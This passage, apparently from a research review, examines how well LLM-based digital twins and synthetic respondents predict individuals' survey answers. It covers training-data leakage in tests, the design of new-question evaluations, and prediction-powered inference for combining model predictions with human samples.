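Researchers can also use human answers to improve the persona instead of the model's weights. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) does this for the 40 purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500. Its method searches a person's record for the few answers that matter for such decisions and learns a written rule for using them.

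The researchers first had a language model read the purchase questions, propose six traits that might influence the decisions, and collect the answers relevant to each trait from people's records. They then had GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, predict purchases with and without this information, and kept a trait only if it raised accuracy. This step used 20 participants' decisions about 20 products. The two traits they kept were restraint in spending, based on four survey questions, and a preference for distinctive brands, based on three.

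The method also compared ways of combining the traits, and a rule that applied each trait separately, when it was relevant to the product, worked better than one that required a particular combination of both. For instance, if Carol had said that she loses interest in brands everyone buys, the rule would make her less likely to buy a well-known fruit drink, whatever her spending habits.

Deng and colleagues then fixed the traits and the rule and tested them on 30 other participants and the 20 remaining products. With the complete survey record, GPT-5.4-nano matched 57.3% of participants' original answers and 55.8% of their retest answers. With only the seven selected answers and the rule, it matched 62.3% and 62.6%. Larger models given the complete record did not do significantly better than GPT-5.4-nano did with the selected answers and the rule. The gain therefore came from selecting and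 interpreting information already in the record, which supports the idea that the twins had not used relevant parts of the records.

The result comes from a small test and is still far below the 85% of decisions that participants repeated. Matches on yes-or-no decisions don't show whether the model got better at telling buyers apart or just learned how readily people buy such products in general. The test used new people and products but the same type of decision as in training, and a rule about spending and brands would help little in predicting whether Carol supports the solar subsidy.

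## Why tests need questions written after the model was trained

Socrates did well on the SocSci210 experiments used in its training and poorly on the rest. Researchers could discover this because Socrates's creators had reported which experiments they used. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text went into GPT-4.1, so a researcher who tests it with a well-known questionnaire can't rule out leakage, which means that the training data contained the test questions, their results or the respondents' answers. A question is certain to be new to a model only if someone wrote it after the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data.

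### What can leak

Four kinds of material can leak, and they raise different scores.

| Leaked material | What a model could do with it | Scores it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording and answer keys | Recognize a scale and give consistent or correct answers | Agreement between related items, accuracy on knowledge questions |
| Published averages and group tables | Give everyone the typical answer, or the typical answer of their group | Accuracy, normalized accuracy, correlation across questions and, within limits, correlation across people |
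| Published findings | Reproduce the effect of an experiment | Agreement with human effects, correlation across people who saw different versions |
| Respondents' own records | Recognize a person and reproduce their answers | Every score |

Averages, group tables and findings can make a model look right about people in general, or about Republicans in general, without any knowledge of Carol. Suppose a model remembers all of them perfectly. Its prediction for person $p$ on item $i$ is then

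$$\hat z_{pi} = \bar z_i + a_{g(p),i} + b_{c(p),i},$$

where $a$ is the published gap between the person's demographic group $g(p)$ and everyone else, and $b$ is the published effect of the version of the question $c(p)$ that the person saw. Carol and Diane belong to the same group, so the model predicts the same answer for both whenever they see the same version.

The de-meaned R² of such a model therefore can't exceed η², the share of the variation that lies between groups and versions. For the two groups with 60% and 40% support for the solar subsidy, η² is 4%, so a much higher score can't come from leaked tables about those groups. Leaked tables could still give a model better accuracy than most of the twins tested so far, because the item mean alone is enough to do that.

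Leaked personal records are harder to detect, because they would raise the same scores that are meant to measure individual prediction. Academic surveys often release each participant's anonymized answers. According to Peng and colleagues, researchers have downloaded Twin-2K-500 about 15,000 times, and it includes the participants' answers to the test questions. This kind of leakage is less likely than the others, because a model would have to memorize long tables of answers and then recognize a participant from the persona.

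### New people, new questions, new topics and later dates

Researchers call a test "out of sample" when they didn't use the test material to build the model. The phrase covers several kinds of test. A model trained on other people's answers to the solar question might have to predict Carol's, in which case only the person is new. A model given Carol's views on energy might have to predict her answer to an energy question that nobody has asked before, or her opinion of hiring algorithms, which is a new topic. Or it might have to predict her answer when researchers ask her the solar question again a year later.

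*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) shows how much the choice of test questions matters. Imam trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for population groups in about 40 European countries. The model takes the national result for a question and predicts how a group's answers differ from it. Imam founded the company that sells simulations based on this model, but also reports the unfavourable results.

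One test used surveys fielded after the release of the base model that Imam trained further. About 85% of the rows repeated a question from an earlier wave. A simple rule did better here than the trained model. The rule added the previous wave's gap between the group and the country to the new national figure. Matching the real distributions would require changing 4.1% of the rule's answers, compared with 4.6% of the model's.

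Another test used 278 questions whose wording did not appear in Imam's training data. On these questions, the rule did no better than giving every group the national figure. Both had an error of about 5.5%, while the model's error was 4.5%. Recalling the last wave's results was therefore enough to predict the later surveys but did not help with the new questions.

Even these tests weren't entirely new. The later surveys mostly contained old questions, and Imam acknowledges that most of the new questions come from surveys fielded before the base model's release, so the results may be in that model's training data. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 beat the simple rule on the later surveys, with errors of 3.7% to 3.9%, but a survey too recent to be in one model's training data may be in another's.

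### When the persona contains the answer

A question is a poor test of prediction if the persona contains the answer, even when the training data don't include it. Suppose Carol's record says that she strongly agrees with public grants for rooftop solar panels. No model could have seen the results of a newly worded question about a solar subsidy, but it could still get her answer right by copying her earlier one.

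This could happen in one of the 19 new studies. It used a questionnaire on minimalism, which measures how much people prefer owning few things and living in uncluttered rooms. The 200 participants had answered it in February 2025, as part of the record that became their persona, and they answered it again in June. Across participants, the two scores had a correlation of 0.75, so a program that copied each person's February score into the June questionnaire would achieve the same correlation, nearly four times the twins' average over all the new outcomes.

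The study also included questions that weren't in the record. Participants chose between minimalist and fuller versions of an apartment, a wardrobe, a bedroom and a home office. Their choices correlated with their minimalism scores at 0.44 to 0.56. The twins' choices followed their scores more closely, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.65. One twin explained a choice by citing its preference for patterns, colours and personal touches. A closely related answer in the persona can therefore help a model rank people while making each simulated person too consistent.

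Removing exact duplicates, as Toubia's and Park's teams did, leaves similar questions in the person's record. To measure how much these help, a simple baseline program could find the recorded question most similar to each test question, convert its answer to the test question's scale, and use that as the prediction. If a language model did no better than this baseline, its main contribution would be finding the relevant answer in the record.

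### Later answers from a Dutch panel

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* compared personas built from people's answers before 2023 with the same people's later answers. The answers came from the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys a random sample of Dutch households.

The panel has core surveys, which repeat the same questions about subjects like health, work and politics, and one-off surveys on particular topics. In one task, the model predicted a person's answers to one-off surveys from their earlier core answers. In the other, it predicted core answers from earlier one-off answers. The model therefore couldn't copy last year's answer to the same core question, although related questions could still appear in both kinds of survey.

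The researchers selected 500 people for each task, favouring those with many recorded answers. They gave three models different amounts of information about each person. The table shows how often the models' answers to the core questions exactly matched the person's. GPT-5.4 also answered with an empty persona.

| Information about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
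| None | 47.8% | | |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Information about a person raised GPT-5.4's match rate by 5.3 percentage points, with 2.9 points coming from background facts and 2.4 from earlier answers. The gain from earlier answers was much smaller than the gain Park's team found with interviews and survey answers, but the Dutch background description was far more detailed than theirs, and the design kept the most closely related questions out of the record.

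The personas helped much more with matching the overall distribution of answers. On a distance measure where 0 means the simulated and human distributions are identical, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.53 with an empty persona to 0.31 with the richest one. But when the researchers grouped people with similar answers, the groups in the simulated data usually matched the human ones no better than chance.

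The models did best for people with common patterns of answers and worst for people with rare ones. They also did better on questions that most people answer the same way. Their accuracy differed little by age, sex or type of household. The contrast between common and rare respondents is consistent with models mostly following the typical answer, since giving everyone the most common answer would produce the same contrast. It isn't proof, because unusual people may also be harder to predict even from a good record. Comparing how much earlier answers improve predictions for common and rare respondents would help to separate these explanations.

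The study splits respondents' answers at 2023, but all three models came out well after that, so their training text may have included published results for the answers they had to predict. The study is a good test of whether earlier answers predict later ones, but it can't rule out the possibility that the models learned the average answers in training.

### Classic experiments and new ones

The most direct evidence that published findings affect twins comes from experiments that Peng and colleagues ran on both people and their twins. Two of them tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option they already have. In the organ donation task, some participants read that they were not registered as donors and could join, and others that they were registered and could leave. Peng and colleagues took the exact wording from a famous 2003 experiment. The green energy task offered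 a cheaper supplier and a greener one, with one of them as the default. It came from a 2008 study, but they changed the company names.

Another study used newly written choices between printers, televisions and phone plans. It tested the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of a product makes the better version more popular, and the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes the middle one more popular. A positive number in the table means the effect went in the direction predicted in the literature.

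| Effect | Material | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, organ donation | Original wording | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.92 |
| Default, green energy | Published scenario with new company names | 0.50 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Attraction | Newly written | 0.18 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Compromise | Newly written | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.54 |

On organ donation, the twins reproduced the published result but the human participants didn't. When registration was the default, 88% of the twins stayed registered, compared with 61% of the participants. On green energy, only the participants reproduced the published result. Peng and colleagues think that leakage probably explains the contrast. Another study also fits this explanation. Earlier research had found that reminding people about accuracy makes them less willing to share false headlines. The twins responded as that research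 would predict, but the participants showed no reliable effect when the headlines were about entertainment.

Leakage is plausible but not settled. Only the names were new in the green energy task, which is called novel, and a model that knew the 2003 experiment could easily have known the 2008 one. The two tasks also concern different decisions, and the model may respond more strongly to defaults on some subjects than others. Many Americans have already decided whether to be organ donors, which might explain why the default didn't affect them.

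Published effects don't reliably appear in twins either, even when they are textbook findings. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, Toubia and colleagues found that an arbitrary number influenced the twins' estimates of the height of the tallest redwood tree, as the literature predicts, but not their answers about African countries in the United Nations. The twins also showed the reverse of the sunk cost fallacy, which is people's tendency to continue with something because they have already paid for it. To isolate leakage, researchers would need to run the organ donation task in both its original wording and new wording, on the same people and their twins.

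An experiment's average result doesn't show which people will change their minds, and knowing a published effect did not help the twins much in predicting individuals' choices. They matched 58% of people's choices on organ donation and 69% on green energy, where they had failed to reproduce the default effect.

For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, published through the polling firm Verasight, Morris and Leff invited researchers to submit new survey questions, then put the questions to 2,000 American adults and a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce the human response patterns on both political and other subjects. Because the test included no classic questions for comparison, it can't show whether the questions' novelty caused the failure.

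### Looking for leakage inside the model

Instead of writing new questions, researchers can check whether a model has memorized the old ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* did this for a 2020 Lithuanian survey of 263 employees, which covered attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. Across 37 models, verbatim recall of the 68 items never exceeded 4.7%. Models with higher recall didn't reproduce the human data better on a score that combines properties of the whole sample, such as its distributions and correlations.

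This is some evidence that the models' success didn't come from memorized wording. But a model may know what a questionnaire measures without being able to recite it, and translating an old question doesn't make it new to the model. The Lithuanian items were mostly translations of international scales, and the models' Lithuanian and English answers had a correlation of 0.89, with an average difference of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

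This kind of recall test also can't detect whether averages or findings leaked into the training data. In the same study, the models produced significant indirect effects, in which one trait influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. A model that had learned the theory behind the scales might produce these effects, but so might a model whose answers are too consistent.

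Another possible remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, 2026) tested this with obscure real products, substances and organizations. They paired each with a similar invented name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. The models answered as people who knew little about the subject, and the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item.

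When asked directly, the simulated people always denied knowing the real items. Yet across five models, they rated real items with a favourable record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale, with differences for individual models ranging from 0.19 to 0.41. A model's own knowledge may therefore affect its answer even when it says the person lacks that knowledge.

The extra points could come from familiarity with a real name or from knowledge of the item's good record. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues also tested items with an unfavourable record. If $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{neg}}$ are the differences between real and invented items for favourable and unfavourable records, then

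$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}}}{2}, \qquad \text{content} = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}}}{2}.$$

For household chemicals, the differences were 0.29 and −0.57, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and 0.43 for content. For brands, they were 0.51 and 0.63, which gives 0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for content. The models seem to have used learned information about the chemicals' hazards, while they rated any real brand higher than an invented one. This calculation assumes that familiarity and content have equally strong effects on both kinds of item.

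The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how far the ratings are from real people's ratings. People who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because it sounds more like a real product. If the model's knowledge does affect the answers, it pushes all the simulated people in the same direction. The three kinds of low-knowledge persona differed by only 0.07 points. Such an error would distort the average answer more than the model's ranking of people.

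### What new questions can't settle

A new question may measure an attitude that older surveys already covered. Nobody has published results for Carol's exact question about solar panels, but many published tables show what Republicans think of environmental spending. A model can reasonably use these to predict the gap between groups on the new question, without any leaked results. It still can't learn from them how Carol differs from Diane, so tests with new questions also need the comparison with demographics-only personas.

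Questions about recent events have a different problem. If the government announced the subsidy after the training cutoff, a model may predict Carol's answer badly because its training data contains nothing about the plan. The Pew Research Center's *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) covers "timely and topical" questions in a separate chapter from its general comparison with public opinion. This separation is sensible because a model's failure on recent events may be due to missing news rather than missing information about the person.

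Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races. Synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, versus 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day (both are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight). Election results can't leak into training data before the election, so this is a clean test of averages. But the synthetic data may have done worse because the models knew too little about the candidates, misjudged the voters, or both. The result also doesn't show whether the models could predict an individual's vote.

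Giving people and models the same short briefing before the question can reduce this problem. Scoring by correlation across people also helps if missing the news makes every prediction wrong by the same amount. But news can also change who supports a policy. If a Republican president adopts the solar subsidy, Republicans may move towards it and Democrats away from it. A model without that news would then rank people wrongly, even if it had understood them well before.

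Questions also stop being new once they are published. Peng and colleagues released their data and code so that others could test better twins on the same outcomes. This makes results comparable, but any model trained later may have seen the questions, the averages and the participants' answers. The older Twin-2K-500 questions show no obvious sign of this, since models from 2026 scored about the same on them as the original twins. But if a future model did much better, researchers would need unpublished questions to find out why.

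### A test that could separate these explanations

The following design would address most of these problems:

1. Choose the model first and record its exact version and date. An open-weight model is best, because researchers can keep a copy that nobody can change.
2. Write the new questions after the model's release. Use about 30 published questions in their original wording, 30 that test the same things with new wording and examples, and 30 on subjects that people's records barely cover. Include a briefing for any question that depends on recent news.
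3. Have readers who don't know the answers mark how closely each question resembles something in the persona, and report the results separately for close and distant questions.
4. Register the questions, the main score and the analysis in advance, and generate the predictions before anyone answers. Imam did something similar for a planned metro closure, publishing a digital fingerprint of the predictions that would reveal any later change.
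5. Ask about 1,000 people who supplied the records, then ask them again about four weeks later. The retest shows how much of the variation in answers to the new questions is stable, which Ahn and colleagues had to assume for the 19 studies. With 1,000 people, a correlation for one question is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, so the test needs many questions to detect a small gain over demographics.
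6. Compare the full persona with an empty one, with demographics only and with the record of another person who has the same demographics. Add the item mean, the copying baseline and a regression trained on other participants' answers.
7. Keep half of the new questions and all their answers unpublished, for testing later models.

The published questions may be easier or harder to predict than the new ones for reasons unrelated to leakage. The regression offers a way to adjust for this, because it learns only from the participants' answers and has no access to the literature. If leakage helps the language model predict individuals, its de-meaned R² should fall more than the regression's when the questions are new:

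$$\text{excess fall} = \left(R^2_{\text{model, old}} - R^2_{\text{model, new}}\right) - \left(R^2_{\text{regression, old}} - R^2_{\text{regression, new}}\right).$$

The figures from Ahn and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. Between the original Twin-2K-500 questions and the 19 new studies, the twins' score fell by 0.8 percentage points and the regression's by 6.4 points. Because the twins' score fell less, there is no sign that leakage helped them distinguish between people on the classic questions. However, the two sets of twins used different models, and the regression had fewer participants to learn from in the new studies, which would lower its score there. Asking the same people both sets of questions and using one model for all the predictions would remove both problems.

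## What a weak individual signal is worth in practice

A model that predicts individuals' answers badly may still help a researcher who only wants to know what Americans think on average. Statisticians can use its predictions without assuming they are accurate, by checking them against answers from a sample of real people. How much the predictions help depends on how strongly they correlate with actual answers across people.

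### Correcting the model with a human sample

Suppose a pollster wants to know the average support for the solar subsidy on the five-point scale. The pollster asks 1,000 people, and a model predicts the answers of the same 1,000 people and of 100,000 others from the same population. The 1,000 people's actual answers average 2.9, but the model's predictions for them average 3.3, which is 0.4 too high. The model's predictions for the 100,000 others average 3.4, so subtracting 0.4 gives an estimate of 3.0.

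The estimate differs from the people's own average of 2.9 because the model predicts slightly less support in the sample than in the population. This suggests that the sample happens to include a few too many opponents, and the method adjusts for that. If the model's predictions have little to do with people's answers, however, the adjustment mostly adds noise. The pollster can therefore give it a weight $\lambda$:

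$$\text{estimate} = \bar z_{\text{people}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat z}_{\text{others}} - \bar{\hat z}_{\text{people}}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this gives the estimate of 3.0, and with $\lambda = 0$ it gives the human average. An error the model makes for everyone cancels out because it appears in both of the model's averages.

Survey statisticians have long used corrections like this, and the modern version is called prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed using it to combine answers from human participants and language models. The people who answer and the people the model answers for must represent the same population. The method also can't correct for the opinions of people who refuse to take part in surveys.

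### The best case

With unlimited model answers, the model's population average has no sampling error. If $n$ people answer, $s$ and $\hat s$ are the standard deviations of the human and model answers, and $r$ is their correlation across people, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{s^2 - 2\lambda r s \hat s + \lambda^2 \hat s^2}{n}.$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = rs/\hat s$, which gives

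$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2).$$

The human average alone has a variance of $s^2/n$, and using the model as well multiplies that variance by $1 - r^2$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives this result as a rule of thumb for planning a study.

| Correlation across people | People needed for the precision of 1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 990 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 960 | 4% |
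| 0.30 | 910 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.78 | about 390 | 61% |

The last row uses the correlation that a perfect predictor of people's settled answers would reach on the Twin-2K-500 retest items. Even that predictor would not replace the human sample under this method, because the people whose answers are used to check it don't answer consistently.

The twins' average correlation of 0.197 in the 19 new studies would reduce the required sample by about 4%. The demographics-only personas' correlation would reduce it by about 2%, so adding hundreds of answers per person saves roughly another 2% of the sample. The reduction is the same whether the correlation comes from the person or the group.

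Unlimited model answers also require unlimited people to describe. Census files can supply demographic descriptions of millions, but a twin needs a real person's record. If $n$ people answer the survey and the model answers for $N$ additional people, the saving is $r^2/(1 + n/N)$. With 1,000 human respondents and 1,000 additional twins, a correlation of $r = 0.2$ saves only 2%. Each record takes hours of a person's time, so collecting records for this purpose makes sense only if researchers reuse them in many surveys.

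At full weight, $\lambda = 1$, the model helps only if $\hat s < 2rs$, which is also the condition for differences between twins to reduce the error of individual predictions. If the model's answers vary as much as people's do, the correlation $r$ must exceed 0.5. Below that, the "corrected" estimate is less precise than the human average.

### Gains in real surveys and experiments

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. A census survey supplied demographic and economic descriptions of more than three million people. On average, the best language models improved the surveys' precision as much as adding 2.6% to 2.8% more respondents would have. For conventional methods trained on human answers, the equivalent increase in respondents was 6.5% to 12%.

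Language models did better than a conventional method when human answers were scarce. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. The conventional method reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model may therefore be the better choice for a question that few people have answered.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used one question about diet and two about politics and economics. Without correction, the four ways of producing model answers missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. After correction with 100 human answers and a well-chosen weight on the model's answers, the errors were 3% to 5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, since adding the model's answers helped only as much as having 1% to 7%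 more respondents, on average. At full weight, the model's answers made the estimates so much noisier that they were only as precise as estimates from about 57 to 68 people alone. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of a limited supply of human answers for correction, not for fine-tuning.

Researchers can also use the predictions to decide which questions to put to more people. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) first gave every question the same number of respondents. With this equal allocation, adding model answers reduced the squared error by 3.6% for Twin-2K-500 and 1.5% for a political survey. For 26 of the 68 Twin-2K-500 questions, the best weight on the model's answers was zero.

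They then assigned more respondents to the questions where more variation would remain after the correction, making the number for each question proportional to the square root of $s^2(1 - r^2)$. Nobody knows this quantity before a survey, so they used past surveys to predict it from the wording of the questions. The total gain rose to 11.4% and 10.5%. But when $r$ is small, $s^2(1 - r^2)$ is nearly the same as $s^2$, the variance of the human answers. Much of the extra gain therefore probably comes from asking more people the questions on which people differ most, which a survey firm could do without simulated respondents.

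The same approach works for experiments. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the organ donation and green energy experiments from the 19 studies, with new twins built on GPT-5.4. The researchers used the twins' predictions to adjust for chance differences between the people in the two conditions. This reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 2% for organ donation and 14% for green energy. A ridge regression on ten facts from people's records did at least as well, reducing the variance by 4% and 14%.

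Arbour and colleagues also used the twins' predictions to fill in how each person would have answered in the other condition. In the human data, making an option the default raised its share by 4 percentage points for organ donation and 25 points for green energy. With the twins' answers filled in, the estimates changed sign, to −28 and −20 points, even though the same predictions had slightly improved the estimate when used as an adjustment.

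### Making up for missing participants

In a stricter test from September 2026, Steven Wang and colleagues asked whether digital twins could restore the precision a study loses when it recruits fewer people than planned. They used 12 two-condition experiments from Twin-2K-500 and the twins' answers that Toubia's team had released.

As with the empty personas, a correlation across everyone in an experiment can partly reflect which version people saw. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of each condition $T$ from both sets of answers:

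$$r_T = \mathrm{Corr}\left(z - E[z \mid T],\; \hat z - E[\hat z \mid T]\right).$$

The median of these residualized correlations was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 were below 0.10. The table shows some of the results. Effects are in standard deviations, and the largest saving is $r_T^2$.

| Difference between the conditions | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Residualized correlation | Largest saving |
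|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit described as a percentage or as a number of lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Politically mirrored versions of a policy | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Price to sell something or to buy it | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Outcomes described as losses or as gains | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| High or low arbitrary number before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |

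In the experiment that described outcomes as losses or gains, the twins came fairly close to the human effect, but their answers were useless for reducing the number of participants needed. In the experiment with lives and percentages, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong but gave the most information about individuals. A researcher therefore can't infer from a good match on the average effect that twins will reduce the number of participants needed.

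If a study has recruited 90% of its planned sample, the twins must reduce the variance by 10% to make up the difference. Even with unlimited twins, this requires a correlation of at least $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.32, but the highest was 0.26. Wang and colleagues drew 500 random samples for each experiment, and the twins could not make up the shortfall at the study's actual size in any of them.

In a smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the method looked feasible in 18% of samples for the best experiment and in at most 3% for any other. These cases were mostly luck, because a small sample sometimes shows a higher correlation than the true one. In the apparently successful samples for the best experiment, variance fell by only 2.9%, not the 11% needed.

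Making up a fixed shortfall is a demanding requirement, and a researcher who already has the twins might welcome a saving of 3%. In the added study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of the six models, at 0.22, compared with 0.19 for Qwen 3.8. But its estimates of the gaps between perceived and actual attitudes were off by an average of 23 points, compared with 16 for Qwen 3.8. GPT-5.4 was therefore the better of the two for saving participants, even though Qwen 3.8 was more accurate when estimating the gaps alone.

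Even with a weight calculated from all the human answers, the largest reduction in variance in that study was 6.9%. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from only 115 people, all six models made the estimates less precise. Most researchers should expect a better result than that, because in this study the correction came from one group of people and the predictions were for another, which magnifies errors in the weight.

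### Twins without people

If nobody has answered the new question, there are no human answers to correct the twins' answers with. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answers missed the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error of a small survey. Squaring 0.352 gives about 0.12, and the average of ten randomly chosen people has a squared error of 0.10 on the same scale. Nearly 1,800 twins thus estimated the average about as well as ten people would. This comparison slightly favors the twins, since a squared error of 0.12 corresponds to about eight people.

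If a model's predictions correlate at 0.20 with people's individual answers, combining them with a survey of 1,000 people can make the survey, at best, as precise as one of 1,042. This doesn't require the model's average prediction to be accurate.

Simulating more answers doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give the example of a test question that 40% of students can answer and a model that puts the figure at 60%. The margin of error is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated students, and with 18 or more it is so narrow that it excludes the true figure. Huang and colleagues propose choosing the number of simulated answers by checking the margins of error on similar questions that people have already answered. The chosen number is roughly how many people the model is worth on such questions,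 and it varied considerably between models and subject areas.

### What different uses require

Shuffling the predictions among people shows which uses depend on individual accuracy.

| Use | What the predictions must get right | Effect of shuffling them among people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating an average without human answers | The item mean | None |
| Estimating a distribution | The share of people giving each answer | None |
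| Improving an average from a human sample | Who answers higher than others | Removes the gain |
| Comparing groups | The average in each group | None if done within groups |
| Ranking people | Who answers higher than others | Makes the ranking random |
| Acting for one person | That person's answer | Assigns the person someone else's answer |

Many uses of simulated respondents are in the first two rows, where a low correlation across people is no objection. That is their best defence, but a company with such a use needs accurate averages, not twins, and the twins' averages were only about as accurate as those from ten people. If the company then surveys people to correct these averages, the value of the model's answers does depend on the correlation across people.

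Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, consider models useful for pilot studies and other exploratory work, but not for confirming a hypothesis without human data. Even in a pilot, a researcher who uses a model to screen ideas may discard few of the bad ones. The paper describes a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects not found in people.

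A model with a small average error can still misestimate the difference between groups. If it overstates Republicans' support for the subsidy by 0.1 and understates Democrats' by 0.1, the overall average can be right while the gap is wrong by 0.2. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predictions were 90% accurate, but the estimated relationship was off by about 30%. Correcting this requires enough human answers in each group and personas with the right demographics, which matter less for a population average. Predictions also usually improve estimates of group differences less than they improve averages, as Wei and Zhu found in their tests.

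A weak signal can have some commercial value for ranking people. Suppose a company wants to contact the tenth of its customers who are keenest on solar panels. If the answers follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.20, about 17% of the customers it picks will belong to that tenth, compared with 10% if it picks at random. That improvement may pay for a mailing, where a wrong choice costs only the postage, but the signal would be a poor basis for deciding who gets a loan or a job interview.

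Acting for one person is the most demanding use. It includes filling in Carol's skipped answer, and also the negotiating or dating on someone's behalf that Peng and colleagues mention as possible applications. Compared with giving everyone the item mean, the best prediction based on a correlation of $r$ reduces the typical error by

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

which is 2% for a correlation of 0.20 and 13% for 0.50. Mistakes about different people also can't cancel out here. If a twin casts Carol's vote in a homeowners' association, Diane's twin making the opposite mistake is no help to Carol.
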